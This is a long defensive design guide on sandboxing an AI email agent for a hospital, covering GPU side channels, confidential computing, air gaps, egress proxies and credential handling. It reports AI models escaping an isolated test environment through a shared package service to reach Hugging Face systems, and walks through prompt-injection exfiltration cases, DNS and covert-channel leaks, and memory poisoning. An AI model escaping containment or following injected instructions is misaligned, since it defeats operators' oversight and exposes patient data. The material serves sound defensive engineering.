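A dedicated host could weaken the hospital's design. In the shared cloud, the code runner and the credential proxy would probably run on different servers. If the hospital rented one dedicated host for both, they would share a physical machine. To keep them apart, the hospital would need at least two dedicated hosts and a fixed rule about which components each may run.

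Separate servers also give little protection if one administrator account controls both. An attacker with that account's credentials can often copy a disk or change a firewall without compromising the hypervisor. A second account prevents this only if no credential works in both accounts and there is no open route between their networks.

A shared service can connect otherwise separate machines. In an incident that Trickest describes, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests used a shared infrastructure service to communicate with each other and reach the internet. The incident spread to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and for nearly a week neither organisation recognised that AI agents had caused it.

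An on-premises machine removes the dependence on a cloud provider. Until recently, it usually also meant using an open-weight model, which tends to be easier to fool with prompt injection. Proprietary models are now becoming available on-premises. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes Google's Gemini models running in customers' own data centres, and *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) reported in December that AWS and Anthropic were moving towards a similar offering.

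An organisation that moves from the cloud to its own machines takes over the maintenance that its provider used to do. When PwnEscape became public, AWS reported that its main services were unaffected, but anyone running their own KVM servers had to check and patch them. A hospital with a small technical staff may be safer with two well-separated cloud accounts than with its own poorly maintained server.

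Some isolated sites receive data through a one-way link, or data diode. In an optical diode, the sending computer has only a transmitter and the receiving computer has only a receiver, so neither a software flaw nor a stolen password can make data flow backwards. The receiver cannot report missing data, so the sender usually repeats the data or adds enough redundancy to repair errors. Strictly speaking, a site with such a link no longer has an air gap, but a compromised component inside still cannot use the link to send anything out. If the site adds a second link in the outward direction, its safety depends on what data that link lets out.

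The hospital could put a one-way link from the proxy to the log. An attacker who controlled the proxy could add false entries but could not read the log over that link. The log software would still have to refuse any command to change or delete earlier entries, because the link can carry commands as well as entries. Staff would have to read the log at the machine that stores it.

### Why graphics processors are harder to share

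Large models usually run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which are expensive, so operators want several components to share each one. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature divides a GPU into as many as seven parts, each with its own computing units and its own share of cache and memory.

*Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues) found that this division still leaks information. When a program in one part starts a calculation, certain memory reads in the other parts slow down. An attacker could time its own reads to tell which language model a neighbour was running and estimate the number of input and output tokens.

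*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) describes another leak in Nvidia's Grace Hopper, a chip module that joins a processor and a GPU. Hardware counters determine which data to move into the GPU's memory, and all the MIG parts share one pool of them. The containers also share one GPU driver, the software that controls the device. An attacker could estimate the length of a neighbour's prompt with an average error of 4.6 tokens. Nvidia replied that it did not consider this a security issue because the leaked information was too coarse.

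An attacker would learn little about a patient from prompt length alone. The more serious result for an isolated deployment is that two programs under an attacker's control could use the same hardware to communicate at about 8,500 bits a second. At that rate, a compromised component with no network connection could send a one-megabyte file to the other program in about 16 minutes.

Other attacks do more than measure time. According to heise online's *GPUBreach*, researchers disturbed a GPU's memory until a program could read and write all of it, then used flaws in Nvidia's driver to gain full control of the host. Alex Zenla of Edera told LinuxInsider that GPU security is about a decade behind CPU security. Zenla says many GPU drivers are large, closed-source programs with kernel privileges, so one error can expose the whole host. Edera sells GPU isolation and has a commercial interest in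 that estimate, but the attacks give it some support.

Giving each component its own GPU in the same server removes most but not all of these problems. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker on one GPU spying on a language model on another. Both used the server's main memory, so the model's traffic slowed the attacker's reads. The attacker could estimate the length of each answer very accurately from these delays. If a model's refusals were shorter than its answers, the attacker could also tell whether it had refused a request, with a balanced accuracy of up to 95.5%.

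This attack needs a model that constantly moves data between the GPU and main memory. A common production setup with short bursts of traffic did not leak measurably, and the complete attack failed on about a third of new model processes. The signal almost disappeared when Song and colleagues placed the two programs on separate memory controllers, which some servers with two processors allow, and running the programs on two separate servers would remove it completely.

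Components can also share the software that serves the model. One server program often handles requests from many model instances and keeps a cache of text it has already processed. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey, cites studies showing that such shared caches create a side channel through which a malicious user could reconstruct other users' prompts. The hospital should therefore give the reader and the actor separate model servers, even if both run the same model.

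The safest arrangement within one computer is to give a single virtual machine a whole GPU, but the GPU is then idle whenever that virtual machine has no work. If the reader component would keep a GPU busy 10% of the time and the actor 15%, one shared GPU would be busy 25% of the time, while two separate GPUs would average 12.5% and cost twice as much. The hospital can reduce the extra cost by running a smaller model for the reader component on a cheaper GPU.

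### Confidential computing

Separate machines protect components from one another, but whoever administers a machine can normally read everything on it. Confidential computing addresses that problem. AWS's *Confidential computing* defines it as the use of special hardware and its built-in software to protect code and data from outside access during processing. The hardware blocks the host's operating system and hypervisor from reading a component's memory, which it usually also encrypts.

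The owner also needs proof that the host has started the right software. This is called attestation, and it works as follows:

1. The host loads the component's software into protected memory.
2. The hardware calculates a fingerprint of that software and signs it with a key that the host cannot use.
3. The component sends the signed fingerprint to its owner.
4. The owner compares it with the expected one and sends passwords or model weights only if they match.

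*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a whole agent by putting the harness, the model and the outside applications into separate confidential virtual machines on one device, using Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture. The host's hypervisor, about 300,000 lines of code, still assigns memory and processor time but cannot read what is inside them. The owners have to trust a much smaller program of about 27,000 lines, along with the hardware and its firmware.

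The protection added little delay. With GPT2-Medium, a small model from 2019, a typical chatbot query took 98.25 seconds with the protection and 93.45 seconds when the parts ran as ordinary processes. This 5.14% overhead was the highest of the four end-to-end comparisons. With Llama-3.2-1B, the overhead was 4.23%. The overhead relative to ordinary virtual machines stayed below 2.53% in every test.

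These figures may not apply to a hospital's servers. Arm's design was not yet available in commercial hardware, so Abdollahi and colleagues used a prototype on a small development board, where the confidential virtual machines could not yet use a GPU. Text generation was so slow on the board that it could hide a fixed delay in communication between the parts. Their threat model also excluded side channels and physical attacks, so the results don't cover the leaks between neighbours described above.

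Neither confidential computing nor a container stops prompt injection. If the hospital ran its original single agent in a confidential virtual machine, attestation would correctly confirm that the agent's software was unchanged, but a malicious email could still make the agent send out patient records.

Confidential computing is more useful for the credential proxy. AWS's Nitro Enclaves are isolated virtual machines that run beside a customer's instance without sharing its memory or cores. An enclave has no network connection or permanent storage, and even the instance's administrator cannot log in to it. The hospital could keep the code that uses its passwords in an enclave and have the instance relay encrypted traffic to the database. But an attacker who controlled the instance could still send requests to the enclave, so the enclave itself would have to enforce the limit of one record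 per case.

### Which components should move first

The first separate machine should go to the component whose compromise would do the most damage. In the hospital, that is the credential proxy. If all the components run on one server, an attacker who escapes from the code runner can reach all 200,000 records.

If the proxy has its own server, the same escape exposes the reader and the actor but not the passwords. The attacker can see only the records that the proxy releases during the attack, which is at most 1,440 a day if the proxy allows 60 cases an hour. This is still a serious breach, but it is less than 1% of the total, and the hospital has time to notice it.

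The code runner should get the third server because it is the component most likely to run an attacker's program. With the code runner on its own server, an attacker who escaped from it would not gain access to any other component. Putting the reader and the actor on separate machines is a lower priority. An attacker who moved from one to the other could control replies and see the current records, but the proxy would still limit both.

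Even on its own server, the code runner still needs a new microVM for each attachment.

### A commercial model behind an air gap

An air gap suits agents that work on a fixed collection of sensitive files, and some governments already use commercial models this way. The email assistant cannot work behind an air gap because it has to receive and answer mail.

Google sells a version of its cloud that runs on the customer's premises with no connection to Google. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes the installation. Google first surveys the site's space, power and cooling, and a hardware supplier delivers the equipment already built into racks. Someone then downloads the software on a connected computer, carries it in on a portable drive, and compares its checksum (a short fingerprint of the file) with the expected one. The site also needs a downloaded copy of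 the documentation.

According to Google Cloud, the US government has authorised the product for Secret and Top Secret work, and Gemini is available on it. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* lists three Singapore government agencies among the early users of Gemini on Google's on-premises systems.

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which does nuclear weapons research for the US government, has a commercial model on a classified network. The lab announced in August 2025 that its Venado supercomputer was running OpenAI's o3 (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Researchers from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia share the system under the agreement described in OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*.

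A closed network keeps outsiders out, but it does not separate these users from each other. Venado also uses Grace Hopper chips, the type on which Nazaraliyev and colleagues found leaks. Those leaks could matter if the laboratories divided one chip between projects whose data must be kept separate.

An air-gapped site has several costs that a cloud customer avoids:

- **Idle capacity.** The site has to own enough hardware for its busiest hour and cannot rent more for an afternoon.
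- **Late models.** Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, but announced support for it in air-gapped environments only in April 2026, as Forrester's *Google Cloud Next 2026* (2026) noted. Newer models generally resist prompt injection better, so a site that waits for updates may be running one that is easier to fool.
- **Manual transfer.** Staff have to carry in every update. For Google's smaller air-gapped appliance, Google Cloud's *Update and patch device* tells them to download the files and transfer them to a special upgrade machine. Urgent security fixes take the same route.
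- **No web tools.** The agent cannot search the web, call an outside service or download a missing software package. The site has to keep local copies of whatever the agent needs.

The site also has to replace the services that normally come with a cloud model. *Disconnected AI, more than just GPUs and open models* (Galpin-Swan, 2026) lists monitoring, identity checks and audit among the things an organisation must build inside the boundary. Galpin-Swan works for DXC Technology, which sells this kind of engineering, but the list is still worth taking seriously for anyone who has budgeted only for GPUs.

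Buyers should also confirm which models they will get. One page of Google's documentation, *Available Generative AI models*, lists only two for the air-gapped product. Both turn text into numbers so that software can compare passages, so neither can run an agent.

### Documents carried in by hand

An air gap does not keep out prompt injection, because a document carried across it can contain a hidden instruction. The checksum on Google's software can show that the file is the one Google published, but a similar check on a stranger's document would show only that nobody had changed it since the stranger wrote it.

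The hospital might use an air-gapped agent to summarise letters from other clinics, which staff bring in on a drive. An attacker could use white text to hide an instruction in one letter to leave the patient's penicillin allergy out of the summary. The attacker doesn't need a connection to the agent or a response from it. If the agent can also change records, the attacker could instruct it to delete the allergy from the patient's record too.

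The site therefore still needs a separate reader for each document, an actor with narrow rights, and a sandbox for opening files. It also has to control the drives. If staff carry results out on the drive that brought the letters in, malicious code could hide patient records on it and send them out once someone plugs the drive into a connected computer. A drive that has entered the site should stay there, and results should leave on a different one after staff have checked exactly what it contains.

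## Controlling what crosses the boundary

A component needs some openings to the outside to be useful. The hospital's code runner has to receive an attachment and return its text, and the reader has to reach its model. An attacker who takes over a component can use the same openings, so each opening needs its own rule. Fixed types already restrict what the reader can send to the actor. The remaining openings are the network, credentials, files, shared internal services, and memory that persists between sessions.

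*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) proposes that an agent should start unable to reach any destination. A policy authority then grants it narrow permissions, each specifying a destination, the type of data that may go there and the purpose. The agent cannot grant itself permissions, and the authority can withdraw them at any time.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose an outside provider runs the reader's model, and the reader's container has no network of its own. Its only way out is a socket that it shares with the host. On the other side of the socket is an egress proxy, a program outside the container that decides which traffic may leave. Anthropic describes this arrangement in its guide for operators. A call to the model goes through it like this:

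1. The reader's software sends its request to a port inside the container. In place of the provider's key, it includes a placeholder.
2. A relay passes the request to the socket. A microVM uses a virtual socket for the same purpose.
3. The egress proxy compares the destination with its list of allowed hosts and refuses anything that is not on the list.
4. The proxy looks up the host's numerical address, checks that it is not an internal one, and connects to exactly that address.
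5. It replaces the placeholder with the real key and sends the request over an encrypted connection.
6. It logs the time, the component, the destination and the result, and returns the provider's answer.

The proxy does the lookup because a lookup can carry data out. If a compromised component looks up `penicillin-allergy.attacker.example`, the query goes to the attacker's name server, which can record it. Ghosh cites a September 2026 report from OpenAI about a research agent that reached an outside chatbot through name lookups, which its network filter did not cover. Ghosh's Tracekit Box therefore looks up an unlisted name only after its policy program and a person on the host have allowed the connection.

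The proxy closes another gap by connecting to the same address it checked. Otherwise, an attacker, who controls the answers for their own domain, could give a harmless address for the check and an internal one for the connection. On a cloud machine, the metadata address is an especially valuable target because programs can obtain the machine's temporary credentials there. Tracekit Box blocks this address even if the operator's list allows it. In the healthcare deployment that Maiti describes, the agents that audit security are allowed to contact it, so an attacker who compromised one of them could obtain credentials that the design otherwise keeps away from agents.

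These checks work only if the component has no route around them. Many programs read the proxy's address from the `HTTP_PROXY` setting, but a program can ignore it, and the standard `fetch` function in Node.js does so by default. In a container without a network, a program that ignores the setting fails to connect. If the container has a network, the operator also needs a firewall rule. The test environment in *Permission Denied* (2026) has a rule that rejects any traffic from the agent's user account, or from programs the agent starts, unless it goes through the proxy.

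The operator also has to decide what happens when a control fails. Tracekit Box refuses all further connections if its policy program stops answering. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, if Claude Code's sandbox cannot start, by default it displays a warning and runs commands without the sandbox. A high-security deployment should turn on the setting that treats a failure to start the sandbox as an error.

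### Why host names are not enough

Most connections use TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS. A simple egress proxy can read the host name and port but not the encrypted stream it forwards. It therefore cannot detect which function the component is calling, whose account the component is using or what data is being sent.

The host name may also be false, because the component supplies it. In domain fronting, a program puts an allowed name in the visible part of the connection and a different one in the encrypted part. If both sites use the same hosting network, that network may deliver the request to the site named in the encrypted part. Claude Code's built-in proxy has this weakness. Ghosh's proxy requires the name in the TLS handshake to match the requested host, but it cannot detect a different name inside a connection that it does not decrypt.

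To read the request, the proxy has to end the encrypted connection itself and open a second one to the destination. Anthropic lists what this requires:

- The proxy must run outside the component's container.
- The component must trust a certificate authority that belongs to the proxy, so that it accepts the proxy in place of the real site.
- The operator must route the component's traffic through the proxy.

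Passwords and patient data pass through such a proxy in readable form, and anyone who steals its signing key can impersonate websites to the component. Ghosh limits this danger by giving each sandbox its own certificate authority, valid only for the hosts whose traffic the proxy needs to read.

The hospital can avoid decryption because it controls the software on both sides of the socket. Its reader can send an unencrypted request through the local socket, and the egress proxy can check the request before making the encrypted connection. Claude Code has a setting that does this for calls to the model. For other services, the operator can write a tool that passes a short request to a program outside the boundary.

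A proxy that reads requests can enforce more specific rules. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* explains that Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, has no internet access by default while it works on a cloud task. An operator who turns access on can restrict it to certain domains and to the request methods GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which normally retrieve information without changing anything. Restricting the methods blocks ordinary uploads, but a GET request can still leak stolen text in the web address if it goes to a server that the attacker can read.

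### What approval of a domain allows

In Anthropic's internal exercise, a planted prompt got Claude to send out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. A short list of allowed domains would have stopped the transfer because the outside address would not have been on it. However, files got out of Claude Cowork even though it had such a list.

Cowork could contact only approved domains, including `api.anthropic.com`, which it needs to work. The security company PromptArmor found that access to this domain was enough for an attacker to steal files. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which appeared two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a preview, attributes the problem to a known but unfixed isolation flaw. Willison (2026) reported the finding under the same title on 14 January.

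According to Anthropic's own later report, a malicious file in the user's work folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them with the attacker's key. The egress proxy allowed the upload because its destination was on the list. The virtual machine worked as designed, but the attacker could collect the files from their own account.

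Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that reads each request to its service. The proxy accepts only the token Anthropic issued to that session, so it rejects a key brought in by an attacker. It also blocks headers that could make the server fetch something for the caller.

The table applies three possible rules to requests for the same domain. The last column goes further than the fix that Anthropic describes.

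| Request to the approved domain | Rule checks the host name | Rule also checks the session's token | Rule also checks the function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model call with the session's token | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| File upload with the attacker's key | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| File upload with the session's token | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |

The upload in the last row is less dangerous because the file stays in an account the attacker does not control. A component that never needs to upload files should still not be able to.

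Anthropic concluded that each entry on its list of approved domains grants a capability, though it had thought of the list as a filter on destinations. Approving a domain approves every function anyone can reach there, including functions the owner adds later.

By that measure, many common allowlists are broad. The list in *Permission Denied* has 205 domains and is adapted from the default list for Claude Code on the web. Codex's preset for software development has about 70 domains, including `github.com` and `gitlab.com`. Anyone can open an account on either site and receive data there. Anthropic warns that allowing `github.com` can create a path for data theft.

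Short lists can have the same problem. Maiti's operations agents may contact three hosts, one for the model and two for the messaging services Slack and Telegram. Maiti argues that these agents cannot reach an attacker's mail server or web address, whatever instructions they receive. But an attacker can also have a Slack workspace or Telegram account, and a rule that checks only the destination would allow messages to it as well as to the company's own.

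Anthropic put Cowork's new proxy inside the virtual machine because the source of a request can be identified only there. On Anthropic's servers, a request from Cowork looks like one from any other customer. But an attacker who gained administrator rights inside the virtual machine might be able to bypass the proxy. The hospital can identify its containers from outside, so it should keep its proxies outside them.

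The proxy that failed in Cowork was Anthropic's own. An organisation should therefore use an established proxy where it can, such as Envoy or Squid, and write as little of its own code as possible.

### Rules about the data itself

A proxy can check the token and the function and still let private data go to the wrong recipient. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with GAAP, a system that lets users decide which data each recipient may receive. For example, when an agent is checking its user in for a flight, GAAP asks the user whether the airline may have the passport number and saves the answer.

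Data the agent sends to a service can also come back and leave again in another form. Suppose the user later asks the agent to email the airline's confirmation to a friend. The confirmation may contain the passport number, even though the second request doesn't mention it. GAAP logs everything the agent discloses to each service. It treats the airline's later answers as if they contained the passport number and asks the user before sending them to anyone else.

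In Stanley and colleagues' tests, GAAP blocked every attempt to disclose data and lowered the rate of completed tasks by at most 10%. It protects only confidentiality, so an attacker could still make the agent cancel the flight. It also depends on accurate descriptions of what each tool does with its data, and on users who read the questions. The hospital can avoid the questions by writing one rule in advance that allows data from a patient's record to go only to the address in that record and to the actor's model server.

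### Credentials

An agent that holds a key can both use it and reveal it. In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) therefore propose a broker that keeps the key and offers the agent a few narrow actions, such as a web request of a fixed form. The agent cannot pass these actions on to an outsider. They describe a prototype and a plan for testing it against prompt injection.

Hosted services already work in a similar way. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) describes the containers that OpenAI rents to developers. The model and the container receive only placeholders, and a proxy inserts the real values when a request goes to an approved destination.

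If the proxy replaced the placeholder anywhere in a request, a compromised agent could publish the key by writing the placeholder into a public comment. Ghosh's proxy replaces the placeholder in only one header, and only for hosts that the operator has tied to that key. It blocks the placeholder everywhere else in the traffic it reads. It also removes the key from responses, because some servers send back parts of the request.

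An organisation may need several such holders of secrets. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a service that runs agents inside the company's system for automating software projects. All the steps of a job in that system normally share one trust domain, and any process can read the secrets stored there. GitHub moved the agent into a container without secrets. A proxy holds the model token, a separate gateway holds the tool credentials, and a firewall container controls the remaining internet access. GitHub acknowledges that these three privileged containers must be trustworthy, and it leaves covert channels out of its threat model.

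*aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes another such gateway, ranks three ways to stop an agent from bypassing it. The weakest is to scan the agent's configuration for built-in tools that overlap with the gateway's. A better one is to put the agent on an internal network whose only way out is the gateway. The strongest is to keep secrets only on the gateway, so that a tool that bypasses it has no key. A high-security deployment needs the internal network as well, because an agent without any key can still send out the patient record it is working on.

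Keeping the key outside prevents theft but not misuse. A compromised agent can still ask the proxy for anything the key permits, so the key or the proxy has to limit what the agent can do. Cowork's virtual machine receives a single-session token with fewer rights than the user has, and Anthropic can revoke it without logging the user out. The hospital's credential proxy can likewise issue the actor a token for each case that allows only one record and one reply. The token should expire when the case ends.

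### Files going in and results coming out

In Anthropic's exercise, limiting either file access or network access would have stopped the theft. Anthropic still advises limiting both, because an attacker can often use one kind of access to gain the other. An agent with open network access can send out whatever it can read, and an agent that can write anywhere may be able to change a system program to gain network access.

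Copying in only the files a task needs is safer than sharing a folder. Tracekit Box gives the agent a copy of the project without its version history, where old passwords often remain.

GitHub's agents need compilers and other programs from the host, and reinstalling these in each container would have duplicated work and required allowing more network destinations. GitHub therefore shares the host's whole file system as read-only and hides selected paths behind empty folders. This is convenient for programmers, but agents can still read secrets in any path that nobody thought to hide. The hospital's components need few programs, so the hospital should start from an empty file system and add what is necessary.

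Files that come out need as much care, because the host may later run them with greater privileges, as it did with the settings planted through Claude Code's sandbox. Tracekit Box never lets the agent write to the original project. When the job ends, it exports the agent's changes as a patch, which lists the differences in each file. The policy program on the host decides on every file before Tracekit Box writes any of them. Files that could influence the next run, such as the project's automation scripts, need separate permission.

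GitHub treats messages and other changes in much the same way. Its agent can read a project but can only propose changes, which a buffer holds until the agent has stopped. Ordinary software then checks them in three ways:

- It drops any type of change that the workflow's author did not permit.
- It enforces a limit on the number of changes, for example three proposed code changes in one run.
- It removes unwanted content, such as web addresses and secrets.

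The agent has stopped by then, so it cannot try another wording after a refusal. The content check is the weakest of the three. Software can detect a known password, even in several common encodings, but an attacker can invent one that the software cannot decode. The limits on type and number apply whatever the content is.

### Services that several sandboxes share

Two sandboxes with no direct connection are still connected if they share an internal service where one can read what the other writes. In the blast radius calculation, that service belongs in R(c), along with everything that receives its output.

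| Shared service | How it joins components | Safer arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Package mirror, an internal copy of public software packages | Many sandboxes can contact it, and it can contact the internet | A read-only copy, filled in advance, with no outside connection |
| Cache | One component's request leaves an entry that another can read or detect | A separate cache for each level of trust |
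| Queue | One component's message becomes another's input | A separate queue for each permitted pair, with fixed fields |
| Log store | Text from one component reaches any person or model that reads the log | Components can add entries but not read them |

Package mirrors deserve the most suspicion. A mirror that downloads missing packages on demand has internet access, accepts requests from untrusted sandboxes and often runs complex software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the OpenAI models that got into Hugging Face's systems during testing in July 2026 had first left an isolated environment through an internal package service of this kind.

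OpenAI (2026) had called that environment highly isolated, with the package service as its only network access. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said access to such a service meant the environment was never truly sealed.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists the changes that followed the incident. Technical controls now block high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, directly or through another system, except through a caching service that OpenAI provides for specific workflows. Two separate layers restrict network access, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding infrastructure, so a mistake in one does not by itself expose the internet to a workload. Workloads and the services that support them should no longer be able to change their own network rules. OpenAI is also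 isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services.

The remaining caching service is still shared, and its safety will depend on how little the workloads can make it do. Even a legitimate public service can relay data. Ghosh notes that the official mirror for the Go programming language fetches packages on the caller's behalf, so a compromised agent could use it to pass information on.

Often the agent doesn't need a package mirror while it works. Codex runs its setup scripts with full internet access before the agent starts, so they can install the packages the agent will need. The operator should add private files only after setup has finished, since a malicious package could otherwise send them out during installation. The hospital's code runner needs the same conversion software every time, so staff can build one image that includes it instead of having the runner download it.

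Chat systems and ticket trackers are shared services too. After Anthropic's exercise, researchers posted the working prompt to an internal Slack channel for discussion. Somebody pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack, so the researchers added a canary, a distinctive string that would let them detect whether an agent had picked up the text. The hospital's security staff could make the same mistake by pasting a hostile email into a ticket that another agent summarises.

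### Memory that outlasts a session

A new container for every session removes whatever an attacker left in the old one, but not what the agent saved elsewhere. Anthropic names several places, besides a product's memory feature, from which an injection can return each time the agent starts: files of standing instructions, shared work folders and the saved state of scheduled agents.

Suppose the hospital gave its actor a shared notebook for useful facts, and one hostile email led it to save the sentence "Patients no longer need to fast before any procedure." The actor would then read that sentence in every later case, whereas without the notebook the attack would affect only one reply. At 200 messages a day, the error could influence 1,400 replies if staff took a week to discover it.

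Such an attack is also harder to trace, because the session that gives the bad advice contains no hostile email, and the session that received the email may have given a good answer. Every saved entry should record which case it came from and when it was written, so that staff can find and delete everything a compromised session wrote.

Anthropic expects that classifiers that inspect memory at the start of a session will have to become more common. Like other classifiers, they would miss some injections. Limiting what the agent can save is more reliable, and the same types that restrict the reader's messages can restrict what it saves. For example, an assistant that records a patient's preferred language by choosing from a fixed list can't save an instruction in its place. Files of standing instructions should be read-only for the agent, and only staff should change them.

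The hospital's patient records are also a form of memory. If the credential proxy filed each reply in the patient's record, the actor would read its own earlier text in the next case, along with anything an attacker had inserted into it. The proxy should file correspondence in a part of the record that it does not give to the actor.

### Rules for the hospital

The reader and the actor each need a connection to a model server. The hospital should give each its own egress proxy, which runs outside the virtual machine and holds only the key for that server. The credential proxy should not handle these connections, because a flaw in the code that processes the reader's traffic would then expose the database password.

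| Component | Network | Credentials | Files and data | What remains after the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code runner | None | None | One attachment in, plain text out | Nothing |
| Reader | Its own egress proxy | None | The current message and converted text | Nothing |
| Actor | Its own egress proxy and the credential proxy | A token for the current case | Request type, date and selected fields of one record | Nothing |
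| Egress proxies | One model server each | The key for that server | Model calls in transit | Log entries, which they send to the log |
| Credential proxy | Mail server, database and log | Database password and mailbox token | No shared folders | The limits on cases and replies |
| Log | Incoming entries only | None | No shared folders | All entries |

The log previously accepted entries only from the credential proxy and now has to accept them from the egress proxies too. These entries should have fixed fields, such as the case number, the time, the destination and the size of the request. If staff want to keep the original emails for an investigation, they should store them separately, where no model reads them. The link to the log can still be one-way.

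Each egress proxy should accept only the text for the model and build the rest of the request itself, choosing the function, the model and the key. A compromised reader then cannot upload a file, use an attacker's account or turn on the provider's web search. If it tries, the attempt reaches the model as ordinary text.

The credential proxy should release only the fields the actor needs for each type of request, such as the appointment and the standard preparation instructions. Leaving out notes written by patients removes the other route by which hostile text could reach the actor. The actor will then be unable to answer some questions, and those should go to a nurse.

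The credential proxy should hold the actor's reply until the actor has stopped. The proxy then checks that this is the only reply in the case and that it goes to the address on record. If the reply contains a web address or telephone number that is not on the hospital's list, the proxy holds it for a member of staff, because a patient is likely to trust the number in a message from the hospital.

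Anthropic warns that any design with outgoing traffic can still leak data that the agent can read. In the hospital, the reader has to send the patient's message to its model, and the actor has to send part of the record to its own. If an outside company runs those models, it receives that data in normal operation, so the hospital needs either a contract that covers this or its own model servers.

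## Estimating the cost in hardware, delay and model use

The hospital's assistant began as one agent and now has seven components: the code runner, the reader, the actor, the credential proxy, the log, and an egress proxy for each of the two model instances. The extra components use memory, the reader makes its own model calls, and each reply takes longer to produce. Memory and model use account for nearly all of the cost, and the boundaries themselves add little.

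### The added cost of one task

The added cost of a task has four terms:

added cost = c × t + g × M × T + c × Σ nᵢ(sᵢ − 1)dᵢ + Σ (p × x + q × y)

- Start-up costs c × t, where t is the processor time it takes to start the task's sandboxes and c is the price of a processor for one second.
- Memory costs g × M × T. The task holds M extra gigabytes for T seconds, and g is the price of one gigabyte for one second.
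- Slower system calls cost c × Σ nᵢ(sᵢ − 1)dᵢ. A program makes nᵢ calls of type i, each normally takes dᵢ seconds, and the boundary makes it take sᵢ times as long.
- Extra model calls cost Σ (p × x + q × y), where each call has x input tokens at price p and y output tokens at price q. Tokens that the new design saves count as negative.

T depends on how the component runs. A sandbox started for one task holds its memory until the task ends, perhaps 30 seconds later. A component that runs all month also holds memory between tasks, so its T is the length of the month divided by the number of tasks. At 200 messages a day, the hospital handles 6,000 in a 30-day month, so T is 2,592,000 ÷ 6,000 = 432 seconds. Each message then accounts for about 14 times as much memory time as it would with a 30-second sandbox of the same size.

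The added delay is the sum of the start-up time, the extra time in system calls and the extra waits for a model. Memory causes no delay until the server runs short of it.

### Start-up time

According to Anthropic's guide for operators, Firecracker can start a microVM in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of memory overhead. The guide does not describe the test behind these figures, so a designer should treat them as what a minimal machine can achieve. The guest's kernel, programs and files need memory on top of the 5 MiB.

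Even so, start-up adds little delay. If the hospital starts three microVMs for every message, one after another, they add less than 0.4 seconds to each reply, and their start-up time totals less than 38 minutes a month.

Loading software into a sandbox can take much longer than starting the sandbox. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, measured the effect of loading on the platform DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, uses to train and test its agents. They launched 8,192 containers at once across ten servers. When the servers had to download and unpack each container's complete file image first, the workload took more than an hour. When the servers fetched only the data that programs read, it took about 35 minutes, the same as when all the images were already on the servers. Programs in the sampled images read only 4% to 13% of the data.

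In another test, the total running time was 79 minutes when every sandbox unpacked its working files and tools from an archive. Attaching a shared read-only copy instead reduced it to 45 minutes. The hospital can avoid most of this delay by keeping the code runner's single image on the server.

### Slower system calls and connections

gVisor's overhead depends on what the program does. Anthropic's guide puts it at about zero for pure computation, which makes few system calls for gVisor to intercept. Simple system calls take about twice as long, and programs that constantly open and close files can run 10 to 200 times slower. The guide gives no method for these figures either.

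If a document converter opens 5,000 small files, such as fonts, at 20 microseconds each in an ordinary container, opening them takes 0.1 seconds in total. Under gVisor it could take between one and 20 seconds, so an operator should time the real converter on real attachments before choosing gVisor for it. In a microVM, the guest's own kernel opens the files, which is another reason to run the hospital's code runner in one.

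gVisor hardly affects the reader and the actor because they spend most of their time waiting for a model. In the healthcare deployment that Maiti describes, gVisor added about 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection, while the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to reply. At worst, a 500-millisecond reply would take 5 milliseconds longer, an increase of 1%. Reading files in sequence was about 20% to 40% slower, but this did not noticeably delay the agents because they rarely waited for files. Maiti reports these as approximate figures from the company's own workloads and does not describe a benchmark.

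Signing and checking the messages between components also adds little delay. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* reports that each message takes 3 milliseconds to sign and 12 to check. In a workflow with six agents and 15 messages, this added 225 milliseconds to a running time of 4.8 seconds, or 4.7%.

### Why agents hold memory while they wait

An agent alternates between working in short bursts and waiting for the model. While waiting, it uses almost no processor time but keeps most of its memory. The harness still needs the conversation and its connections, and the next command may depend on a program that an earlier command started. The operating system also keeps recently used files in memory in case a program reads them again.

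*TenonAgent* (Zhang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) recorded this pattern in a programming agent. In one representative run, a command briefly needed 469 MB of memory, and about 150 MB stayed in use after it finished, while the agent waited for the model.

DeepSeek's production data show the same imbalance on a large scale. About 90% of its sandboxes used at most 5% of the processor capacity they requested, averaged over their lifetime. The median container lasted 17.4 minutes and the median microVM 15.5, and 1% lasted more than three hours. Many waiting sandboxes can share a processor, but each occupies memory the whole time.

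Virtual machines make this worse because the host does not automatically get back memory that a program inside the guest frees. The guest and the host may also each keep a copy of the same file data.

### How many sandboxes fit on one server

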